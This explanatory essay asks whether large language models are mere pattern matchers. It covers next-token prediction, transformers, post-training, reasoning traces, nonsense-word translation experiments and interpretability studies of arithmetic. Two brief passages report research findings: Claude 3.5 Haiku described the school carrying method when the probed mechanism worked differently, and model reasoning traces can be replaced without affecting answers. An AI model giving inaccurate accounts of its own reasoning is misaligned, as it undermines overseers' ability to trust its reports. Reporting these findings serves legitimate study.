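# Are large language models pattern matchers, and does that limit their general intelligence?

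## Next-token prediction and the two arguments about patterns

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to assign probabilities to what might come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People have disagreed from the start about what explains the models' fluency. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe one camp that credits the models with something like human linguistic and cognitive capacities, and another that attributes their success to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. The disagreement has continued as results have improved. In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Two months later, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reported that researchers were still split over what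 such systems are doing when they appear to reason.

The debate is confusing partly because people argue about three things at once: the task developers train a model on, the mechanism the model learns, and the range of new problems that mechanism works on. Knowing the training task is not enough to determine the other two.

### Tokens, probabilities and surprisal

Language models read and write text as tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token prediction, a model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "To be or not to", nearly all of the probability should go to "be". Most text is less predictable. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the opening "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which "deserved" and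 "expected" should both have relatively high probabilities and "apocalypse" should have a probability close to zero.

To produce text, the program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) distinguish greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so gives the same output every time, from sampling, which picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

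The model's weights, which are the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, determine these probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights. During training, a separate program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that token's probability in the same context. People don't have to label the data because the text already contains the correct next token.

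The quantity that this procedure drives down is the training loss. For language models it is the cross-entropy loss, which is easiest to understand through surprisal, the number of bits by which a token surprises the model:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If that probability is 1/4, the surprisal is 2 bits, since 1/4 is 2 to the power −2. If training raises the probability to 1/2, the surprisal falls to 1 bit. A probability of 1 gives a surprisal of 0 bits, and a probability of 1/1024 gives 10 bits. The loss is the average surprisal over all the tokens in the training text. Software often uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

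The surprisals of successive tokens add up because their probabilities multiply. If three tokens in a row had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals were 1, 2 and 3 bits, for a total of 6, and the probability of the whole sequence was 1/64, or 2 to the power −6. In *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024) turned documents into series of bit counts, one per token, and looked for structure in the series.

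A bit saved because one word usually follows another also lowers the loss exactly as much as a bit saved because a clue eight pages earlier revealed the murderer. In practice, models learn the easier regularities first. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the New York Times trained very small models on texts such as Shakespeare's works and Star Trek transcripts. The output went from random characters to English words in a senseless order, and then to mostly grammatical sentences that were not very coherent. Large models seem to follow a similar path. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites work in which associations of two or three words appear early in training and rare syntactic structures later. This order suggests, but doesn't establish, that the later abilities depend on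 the earlier ones.

### Lookup tables and transformers

The simplest next-token predictor is a table of word pairs. It gives the probability that each word follows another, based on how often that happens in a body of text. Such a table does surprisingly well on common phrases but fails on a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are old". It predicts the verb from the word "cabinet" alone, so it gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

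A table of longer word sequences would help, but it would be too large to fill. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples. Connecting "keys" with its verb here requires sequences of five words, and there are about 3 × 10²³ of those. Almost none of them occur in any body of text, so almost every row would be empty. The information in one row also doesn't carry over to similar rows. Older language models, called n-gram models, were tables of this kind. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) notes that they had no way to register that "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" are analogous.

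Nearly all current language models are transformers, which replace the rows of the table with a computation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise each one using its context. Attention heads supply this context. Each head scores the earlier tokens for relevance to the current one and moves information from the relevant ones to the current position. Every layer has many heads that work in parallel and can specialise. In the cabinet sentence, a head can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the verb is due, even if the two are thirty words apart.

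Some evidence that transformers really do get past neighbouring words comes from controlled training. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which models learned only from text where subject and verb stood side by side, and still made the verb agree when many words came between. A table of word pairs could not have done this. (It is a result about grammar, of course, and a long way from general reasoning.)

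In principle, one could still write out any such model as a table with a row for every possible input. For inputs of just 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that table would have about 10⁴⁷⁰ rows. A transformer with billions of weights can't store a separate answer for each input, so it has to reuse the same machinery across many of them.

Researchers use ablation to find out what part of a trained model contributes. They switch off an attention head, or erase some particular information inside the model, then run it on the same inputs and see what gets worse. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and its subject–verb agreement suffered. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than merely detecting it there, because a model may carry information that it never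 uses. But if one component serves several purposes, switching it off damages all of them. A drop in performance also means little until someone has checked that switching off a comparable component does less harm.

### What happens after pretraining

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage in which developers train a model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of websites, books and code. This produces a base model, which few people have ever used. The journalist Kelsey Piper installed a small, old one, GPT-2, for The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with an invented politician who was "the first president ever to resign under fire" instead of answering. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, it produced a rambling passage about a Mrs Taylor.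 GPT-2 is a weak model, as Piper admits, and its small size partly explains the made-up history. But it failed to treat the question as a question because, in ordinary text, the words that follow a question often don't answer it.

Developers therefore train the base model further. They begin with examples of prompts and good responses, which teach it the form of a conversation. They then use human feedback. Workers compare several responses to the same prompt and choose the best, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses of that kind. More recently, developers have added rewards for correct answers, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This stage does not require any human-written text for the model to match.

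Piper says that today's chatbots, having gone through all this training, are not simply next-token predictors. Some of her readers objected that the later stages are only extra layers on a machine that runs on next-token prediction. Scott Alexander takes up this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). The readers are right about the format, since the model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but the later training changes what a high probability means. In a base model, it means roughly that human text would be likely to continue this way. After the later training, it has more to do with whether a response that continues this way will please a rater or pass a check.

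The later training also produced the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many models now write before their final answer. It began as a prompting technique in 2022, when users found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if told to "think step by step". From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to write such text without being asked. It helps because a model does only a limited amount of computation per token, but each token it writes becomes input for the next. Asked for 17 × 24, a model can write down that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add the two. Millière and Buckner cite theoretical work that found that traces let a transformer solve some inherently step-by-step problems that it could not solve in a single pass.

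How sensible a model's trace looks is weak evidence of whether the model reasoned its way to the answer. Quanta Magazine describes experiments in which researchers in Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of accuracy on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes substitute for readable steps. Researchers on both sides of the dispute acknowledge that these findings may not apply to the most capable commercial models, whose raw traces the companies do not publish.

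### The limiting argument and the scale argument

The critics' case, which can be called the limiting argument, runs as follows.

1. Language models match patterns.
2. Pattern matching cannot yield general reasoning.
3. So language models cannot be generally intelligent.

General reasoning here means drawing correct conclusions across many subjects, including from unfamiliar premises. The argument also depends on two assumptions that its proponents seldom state: that the models only match patterns, and that general intelligence requires general reasoning. "Pattern matching" must also mean the same thing in both premises, but the phrase has several senses.

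Critics reach the first premise by two routes. One starts from how the models are trained. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a passage that Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, called the early GPT models "pattern matching machines" that improve with more data but still lack any cognitive model of the world. The other starts from the models' mistakes. When a model solves one version of a problem but fails on another with the same structure, critics infer that it was relying on shallow associations all along. Studdiford and Lupyan, who think people reason in much the same way, give the example of a model that predicts a broken glass merely because "glass" and "break" often occur together.

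The second premise assumes that patterns cover cases that resemble earlier ones, while reasoning has to work on cases that don't. Kambhampati, a sceptic who draws the contrast less sharply, told Quanta Magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching.

People often confuse this argument with a related one about training data. In 2022 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote, as quoted in The Yale Review, that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Their objection would not apply to a system that also learned from video and from moving around in the world, but the limiting argument still would if all the system did was match patterns in video.

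The reply, the scale argument, accepts that the models match patterns and draws a very different conclusion.

1. Patterns in language repeat from small scales to large ones.
2. General reasoning is a large-scale pattern built on small ones.
3. So whatever suppresses the small patterns also removes the reasoning.

Defenders of the first premise can point to Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who measured surprisal along documents and concluded that language is self-similar, meaning that it has the same statistical character at every scale. Surprising paragraphs follow predictable paragraphs much as surprising sentences follow predictable sentences. They hypothesize that learning short-range patterns helps a model with broader ones. *A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) again describes language as self-similar, measured in bits per token.

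Alexander's reply to Marcus in Astral Codex Ten comes close to the second premise. He suggests, with close to 50-50 confidence, that brains and language models both start with shallow pattern matching and build deeper kinds on top of it, with logic and models of the world among the deepest. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas likewise call pattern matching a "key ingredient" of real intelligence.

The conclusion about suppression goes further than Alexander does. If the scale argument is right, a developer who switched off the attention heads that copy familiar sequences of words, hoping to force a model to reason instead of parroting, would disable its reasoning too. This follows only if "built on" means that reasoning still depends on the small patterns. If the model needed them only while it was learning to reason, it could still reason without them.

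The two arguments differ on whether pattern matching can produce general reasoning, and they imply different results. If the limiting argument is right, models should keep failing at problems unlike anything in their training, however large they become. If the scale argument is right, an ablation that targets short-range patterns should also disrupt long chains of reasoning. Both could be wrong, since reasoning might develop from these patterns during training and then survive their removal.

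## What "pattern matching" can mean

Suppose a model continues "36 + 59 =" with "95". It may be repeating a line from its training text, or it may have run an internal calculation that would also work for 37 + 58. People call both of these pattern matching, but only the calculation gives us reason to expect a correct answer to a new sum. Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for such different processes, so we distinguish four senses below and ask what evidence would rule out each one.

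### Four senses

Verbatim recall means reproducing training text word for word. On this account, a model gets 36 + 59 right because that sum and its answer were in the training text, and it should fail on any sum that wasn't. If a model reliably answers questions that never occurred in training, recall can't explain everything it does. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Language models do memorise some passages, but Millière and Buckner point out that they also produce text found nowhere in their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited.

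A short-range pattern is a regularity among a few neighbouring tokens, such as a common word pair. A model that had learned only these patterns might predict that a number usually follows an equals sign, but it couldn't reliably predict which number. If someone rewrote the start of a paragraph and kept the last few words, its prediction would stay the same. The claim that language models learn only short-range patterns therefore fails if their predictions change correctly when only distant text changes, or if they find the right continuation where short-range patterns favour a wrong one. Models can already make verbs agree with distant subjects, which counts against the claim.

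Templates are more abstract. A template is a form with open slots that different contents can fill, like "all A are B, x is an A, so x is a B". A model that has this template can draw conclusions about newly invented creatures. If a model relies on templates, it should succeed on new material that comes in a familiar form, and struggle when a problem resembles a familiar one but needs a different solution. Refuting this account would require right answers that no form in the training data could produce, which is hard to show because nobody can list the forms that trillions of words contain.

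A learned procedure is a sequence of internal steps that gives correct answers for inputs never seen in training. If a model has one for addition, its accuracy on sums of the same size shouldn't depend on how often each sum appeared online. Researchers should also be able to change its answer predictably by altering an intermediate result inside the model. If accuracy collapses on rare sums, or if altering a supposed intermediate step doesn't affect the answer, that is evidence against a learned procedure.

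All four explanations can apply to the same model. In a single reply, it might quote the Gettysburg Address from memory and then correctly add up a restaurant bill that wasn't in its training data.

"Pattern matching" is also used more loosely, to name the training task. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* uses David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. The phrase describes the problem fairly well, since training rewards a model for exploiting regularities in text, but it doesn't specify the algorithm. Kelly compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river runs where it does.

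### The parrot charge

In 2019 a machine-learning researcher wrote to Scott Alexander that GPT-2 was only a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet. Alexander joked on his blog that the same was true of the researcher's mother. If human brains also work by matching patterns, calling a program a pattern matcher doesn't show that it can't think.

The best-known form of the charge came two years later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The paper is largely about the costs and harms of ever larger language models. It describes such a model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. ("Stochastic" means that chance plays a part.) People now use the phrase "stochastic parrot" for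 models that differ greatly from the ones the paper discussed, and they often take it to imply a permanent limit.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) turned that implication into a testable claim. In their strong version, the claim is that everything a model does can be explained by which tokens tend to occur together, plus some surface-level syntax. In this report's terms, that covers short-range patterns and perhaps the simplest templates.

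They described the rules of invented languages in plain English, gave no example sentences, and chose rules that go against ordinary usage, so that familiar word statistics would disfavour the correct output. They ran four models, one of them both with and without a reasoning trace, and collected 50 outputs for each rule. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most of the models did. A few translations matched a complicated answer key exactly. The tasks were hard and the models varied widely, but a few clear successes are enough to refute a claim that something is impossible.

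The result is weaker evidence against the wider senses of "pattern matching", because a model could follow an invented grammar by treating the description in the prompt as a template and filling its slots. Zimmerman and colleagues present their finding as proof that some abstraction exists, but do not claim that the models understand or reason as people do.

### Passages in nonsense words

The experiments of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas are harder to explain with templates. They take a passage of ordinary English, replace its content words with made-up ones, and ask a model to turn it back into English. One example sentence is "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". On its own, it could describe a man doing almost anything to almost any object. In a longer passage, whose other content words were also mostly nonsense, models translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text,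 was "He dragged a second chair".

*The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, a follow-up by Lupyan and Yang (2026), describes the procedure most fully. A program replaces the stem of each content word with an English-like nonsense string and keeps the ending, so "A boy walked into a store" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". The program also keeps small grammatical words such as "a", "into" and "he", and normally keeps punctuation, capital letters and numerals. Each nonsense word stands for the same real word throughout a passage. Lupyan and Yang instruct the model to ignore any resemblance between the nonsense and real English words.

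To rule out recall, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used texts newer than the models. One was an ESPN item about an American football trade, which they tested on the day it appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which is almost exactly right, and worked out that a team was offering a player a one-year deal for $12 million. It also made many mistakes, such as replacing the Steelers with the Giants and the Dolphins with the Eagles. It changed seven years of "relative mediocrity" to earlier seasons of "steady growth", reversing the writer's verdict. The procedure had left the numerals unchanged, which probably made the sport much easier to identify.

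The other text was a Reddit post, a few days old, from someone who had bought ontbijtspek, a Dutch breakfast bacon, and wanted to know whether people in the Netherlands eat it raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version into a question about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe to eat in the United States. It got most of the specifics wrong but recovered the story, in which a shopper buys something stocked beside similar products, tries a little at home, reads the label, starts to worry, and finds conflicting answers online. When the researchers restored the single word "Netherlands", the model wrote about rookvlees, a Dutch smoked beef, and its translation was close to the original apart from the type of meat.

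Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain this ability through construction grammar, which the linguist Adele Goldberg set out in a 1995 book. According to the theory, people learn a language as a large stock of constructions, rather than as a list of word meanings plus a separate system of abstract rules. Some constructions are as fixed as "kick the bucket". Others have a slot that only certain words can fill. For example, "jog ___ memory" accepts "her" or "Bill's" but not "envelope's". The most general are sentence forms, such as the one shared by "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin".

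These forms have their own meanings. English speakers immediately understand "He sneezed the napkin off the table", even if they have never heard of anyone sneezing an object anywhere, because the form of the sentence means that somebody makes something move.

Construction grammar thus puts fixed phrases and templates on a single continuous scale. It also suggests how one piece of nonsense can help to interpret another. Each construction rules out many fillers for its slots, and several constructions together rule out far more. Lupyan and Yang give the example of "my BLANK and I", where the missing word was "wife". In the original setting, models filled the blank with "partner" or "spouse". In a nonsense passage about training a dog, they filled it with "dog". The template alone allows hundreds of nouns, so the model must be finding words that suit many templates at once and also fit what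 it has learned about marriages and dogs, which is already somewhat like following a procedure.

Two hand-picked cases can't show how often this works, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas wrote in January that their full results were still to come. In February, Lupyan and Yang published results for 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and podcast transcripts. They scored each of GPT-5.1's translations on its similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.59. To see how well a vague, generic text would score, they also compared each translation with a random passage of the same genre, and the average was 0.43. The translations therefore recovered specific content, but how much is harder to judge. Most of the scores lie in the middle of the scale, where Lupyan and Yang admit that a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong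 gist and some right details.

They also tested whether memory affected the scores. They paired nine passages from sources in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, with nine unpublished student essays on the same topics. The familiar passages averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61, which was not a statistically reliable difference. Nine pairs are too few to rule out a contribution from memory, and the one nearly perfect translation in the main set, at 0.99, was of a passage from *Great Expectations*. But a model that relied on recall wouldn't have scored 0.92 on a student essay about a film and only 0.54 on a Wikipedia extract on the same topic.

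In another condition, they replaced every content word with the word BLANK, which removed even the clue that a word had appeared before. To their surprise, the average score didn't fall, although some passages could no longer be recovered and others were recovered better.

Lupyan and Yang report that base models can't do the task, chat models without reasoning training do it badly, and only reasoning models succeed. The base model they tested was fairly small, so size may explain part of the gap. Still, models presumably learn the constructions by predicting text, and later training seems to help them use that knowledge.

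People do far worse, though they don't fail completely. In an earlier experiment, adults read a children's story of about 600 words in which "stronk" replaced "cricket". Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk". No one who hadn't read the story chose it.

Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) summarises a critical reply by Salvaggio, who argues that models transform text rather than write it, and that the quality of a response comes from the human-written prompt. He is right that a person wrote the grammar that guides the translation, but the model has to supply most of the content, which is missing from these passages.

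The results mostly rule out the narrow senses. A model can't recall a text newer than itself, and no table of word pairs has an entry for "ghanc zawk". But the results don't show how the models do it. Lupyan and Yang concede that they have "only the vaguest outlines" of the mechanism, and they can't say whether a model identifies the topic first and then the words, or works up from small constructions.

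### How a model adds two numbers

Addition is simple enough for researchers to trace some of how a model does it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of parts called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They used the copy to form hypotheses, then tested them by changing the activity in the original model.

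For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer. In it, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 fed into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and the nearest such number to 92 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one instead of the two paths they had found.

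The line "36 + 59 = 95" almost certainly occurs somewhere in the training text, so the right answer alone doesn't rule out recall. The stronger evidence against recall is that the same last-digit feature was active in very different contexts. One was a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting 36 years from 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised citation would not explain why the last digit changed to match the new sum.

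These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four other models and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They examined individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, while the models completed prompts such as "226 – 68 =". In an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to produce the right answers. They could classify 91% of these 3,200 neurons as following simple rules, or heuristics. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Many of the rules slightly raise the score of every answer that fits them, and the model answers 158 because that answer's score rises the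 most in total.

To check that the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off one kind at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still pointed to the right answer. They concluded that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) adds that these heuristics are fairly specialised, since removing the neurons that implement them ruins arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

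Other researchers have found a more orderly method in models of similar size. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them using the Clock algorithm, which treats a number as an angle on a dial and adds by turning the dial further. They regard this as striking evidence that models trained on ordinary text learn complex mathematical algorithms.

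The two descriptions may be closer than they look, because an exact method can consist of inexact parts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains this with a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do. For a dial with n positions, a simplified score for each candidate answer c to the sum a + b is:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

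Here k is the speed of the dial, the number of full turns it makes while counting from 0 to n. The correct answer always scores 1. On a slow dial, its neighbours score almost 1 too. With n = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, and a little noise could make the transformer choose it. With k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. Other wrong answers score high on the fast dial but low on the slow one. The transformer runs several dials at different speeds and adds up the scores, so the correct answer has clearly the highest total.

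Many partial rules that jointly give the right sum might count as a procedure, and they at least don't seem to be a list of answers. Llama 3 treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, and there are about half a million ways to add two such numbers without going over 1,000. A few thousand neurons can handle that many sums only if each rule covers a large number of them. The school method also relies on memorised one-digit sums, plus a rule for carrying, and a child who uses it is following a procedure.

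The important difference between the methods is the range of problems they cover. Carrying works for numbers of any length, while a bag of heuristics is not guaranteed to work outside the range it was trained on and sometimes fails within it. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer too little support. One could also object that thousands of votes cast in no particular order are not a sequence of steps. This objection is weaker for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for the inputs feed the lookup table, which then feeds the sum. It is probably fairest to say that these models have learned a procedure, but an approximate one that works over a limited range.

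The limits don't seem to come from transformers as such. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately, then reverse-engineered and verified its algorithm. How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. People calculate one digit at a time, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that reads numbers that way might behave differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports the warning with its finding that, in models trained from scratch on addition, the splitting determined whether the dial-like representations emerged. The Llama and Claude studies also looked at answers that the models gave immediately, whereas a model that writes a reasoning trace can write down its carries.

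### A dilemma for the critic

Whether language models only match patterns depends on what "pattern matching" means. If it means verbatim recall or matching short-range patterns, the claim is false of current models. The invented languages, the nonsense passages and the edited *Polymer* citation are all evidence against it.

If "pattern matching" also covers templates and learned procedures, the claim that language models are pattern matchers is probably true, but it is hard to say what the term excludes. Zimmerman and colleagues grant that essentially everything in their experiments is pattern matching if patterns can be at any level of abstraction. A good deal of logic is also pattern matching in this sense. Someone who reasons "if it rained, the match is off; it rained; so the match is off" has fitted two statements into a template. Alexander's retort applies to this wide sense, since a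 definition that includes logical reasoning can't show that a language model is incapable of logic.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas accept the wide sense and apply it to people. They cite experiments in which adults who could define an even number still mistook numbers like 798 for odd ones. On their view, people do mathematics and science by extending a pattern-matching mind with tools such as numerals, diagrams and language itself. Their usage excludes the pocket calculator, which adds by the same method whatever the numbers are. But it counts both people and language models as pattern matchers, while the critic needs a sense that separates them.

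The critic could instead say that a model that has learned a real procedure is merely running symbolic rules on unusual hardware. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar argument about neural networks in 1988. Anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", and they argued that networks either can't account for this orderliness in thought or account for it only by implementing a classical symbolic system. But a critic who says this about language models gives up the first premise of the limiting argument, because a model that runs symbolic rules is doing more than matching patterns, in any sense that contrasts with reasoning.

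The critic's best answer is to make a claim about which cases the mechanism can handle, rather than describe the mechanism. Millière and Buckner attribute this position to a "sophisticated skeptic", who distinguishes interpolation from extrapolation. Interpolation means handling cases similar enough to the training examples, and extrapolation means handling cases for which the training data offer little or no support. The sceptic grants that models produce new sentences and correct answers to new sums, but claims that they largely succeed at interpolation and don't extrapolate reliably. This claim is testable because it rules out reliable extrapolation. Some evidence also supports it, since superficial changes to a problem sometimes make performance collapse.

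Using one sense of "pattern matching" throughout also rescues the limiting argument, but makes its first premise harder to support. The argument becomes "Language models only interpolate, and interpolation can't yield general reasoning." The second premise is fairly plausible. The first no longer follows from how developers train the models or from the discovery of a lookup table inside one. Only the models' record on unfamiliar problems can support it.

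The weak point is the word "similar", because similarity can be measured in different ways. A nonsense version of that morning's football news has a vocabulary unlike anything in the training data, but its sentence forms and topic are close to those of thousands of sports reports. A sceptic who picks the measure after seeing the result can count every success as interpolation and every failure as proof of the limit, which makes the claim as empty as the wide sense of "pattern matching". The measure therefore has to be chosen before the test. This is easy enough for addition, where one can train a model on sums of up to six digits and test it on sums of twelve digits. For a mathematical proof or a legal argument, there is no agreed way to measure how far a new problem is from the training data.

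## Whether predicting the next token limits what a model can learn

Critics can also argue from how models are trained, without measuring how new a problem is. Pretraining rewards a model only for giving a high probability to the next token. Shallow word statistics help a lot with this, so they may be all that a model learns. A more careful version of the argument is that some abilities, such as planning ahead, earn too little reward during training for a model to acquire them. There is strong evidence against the simple version, but the careful version seems to be right about at least some tasks.

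### The training task and the learned mechanism

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, replies that the simple version confuses what a process selects for with what it builds. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about having children. The genome is too small to hold a native vocabulary or a mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, brains learn largely by predicting the next sensory input and correcting the connections that caused errors. A child learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding.

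His best example is a task that really is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains and compare that count with the usual width. The researchers found that it represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions and makes the comparison by rotating such curves, a method nobody could have worked out from the training task.

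The comparison with brains is the weaker part of the argument. Alexander calls the match close but not exact and grants that some differences between the two learning processes may be important. A child also acts on the world and sees what happens, while a model in pretraining only reads. But the line-break result doesn't depend on any theory of the brain, and it shows that the training task doesn't determine which mechanism a model learns. It doesn't show that the mechanism will be a good one. *Against LLM Reductionism* concludes that nobody knows which advanced capabilities can arise from this kind of training.

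Writing in The Argument, Piper credits almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour to the training that comes after pretraining. She also says that a chatbot can write grammatical but highly surprising text on request, which seems odd for a system that can only produce the likeliest token. A defender of that view could answer that surprising text is the likely continuation of such a request. One reader replied to Piper that almost all the information in the finished model comes from the base model. They disagree about whether the later training creates abilities or draws out ones that were already there.

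Some people also worry that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* answers with an example borrowed from Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease can still record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model that has to predict the fever needs something like a theory of the disease. So predicting text can be harder than writing it, and the writers' ability sets no obvious ceiling on the model's. But the example shows what excellent prediction would require, and training may not get a model close to that level.

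### A fractal inside a small transformer

Researchers can test what a model learns from predicting the next token by training it on sequences whose source is completely known. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) does this with hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens.

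Their simplest example is a process with three states that follow one another in a cycle. The first emits 0, the second emits 1, and the third emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who starts watching partway through gives each state a probability of 1/3. The chance of being in the second state and seeing a 1 is 1/3, while the chance of being in the third state and seeing a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. So if the observer sees a 1, it is twice as likely to have come from the second state as from the third. The process moves to the next state after each symbol, so it is now in the third state with probability 2/3 and in the first with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is also a 1, it must have come from the third state, and the observer knows that the process is now in the first.

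The general rule for such an update is:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of current probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state while emitting the token x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities total 1.

These probabilities, called the belief state, can contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. Suppose the observer sees a 1 and then a 0. The process is now equally likely to be in the first or the second state, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A newcomer who has seen no tokens would make the same prediction. But if the next token is 0, the observer knows that a 1 must follow, while the newcomer gives it a probability of only 2/3. A model that treated these two situations as the same would predict the next token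 equally well but do worse on the one after. Training on single tokens can therefore reward a model for keeping information about the more distant future.

The fractal appears with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. A belief state gives each hidden state a probability. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. In the experiment, the process stays in the same state 90% of the time and emits that state's letter 85% of the time. An observer starts in the middle of the triangle. After an A, they give state A a probability of 85% and the others 7.5% each. If a B follows, the probabilities of A, B and C become about 36%, 59% and 5%.

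After seeing token A, even an observer who had been certain of state B would give state A a probability of 37%. The update therefore squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, slightly distorted triangle near corner A. Tokens B and C do the same at their own corners. After one token, the belief state must lie in one of three small triangles, after two tokens in one of nine smaller ones, and after ten in one of 59,049. Each part contains shrunken copies of the whole, so the shape is a fractal.

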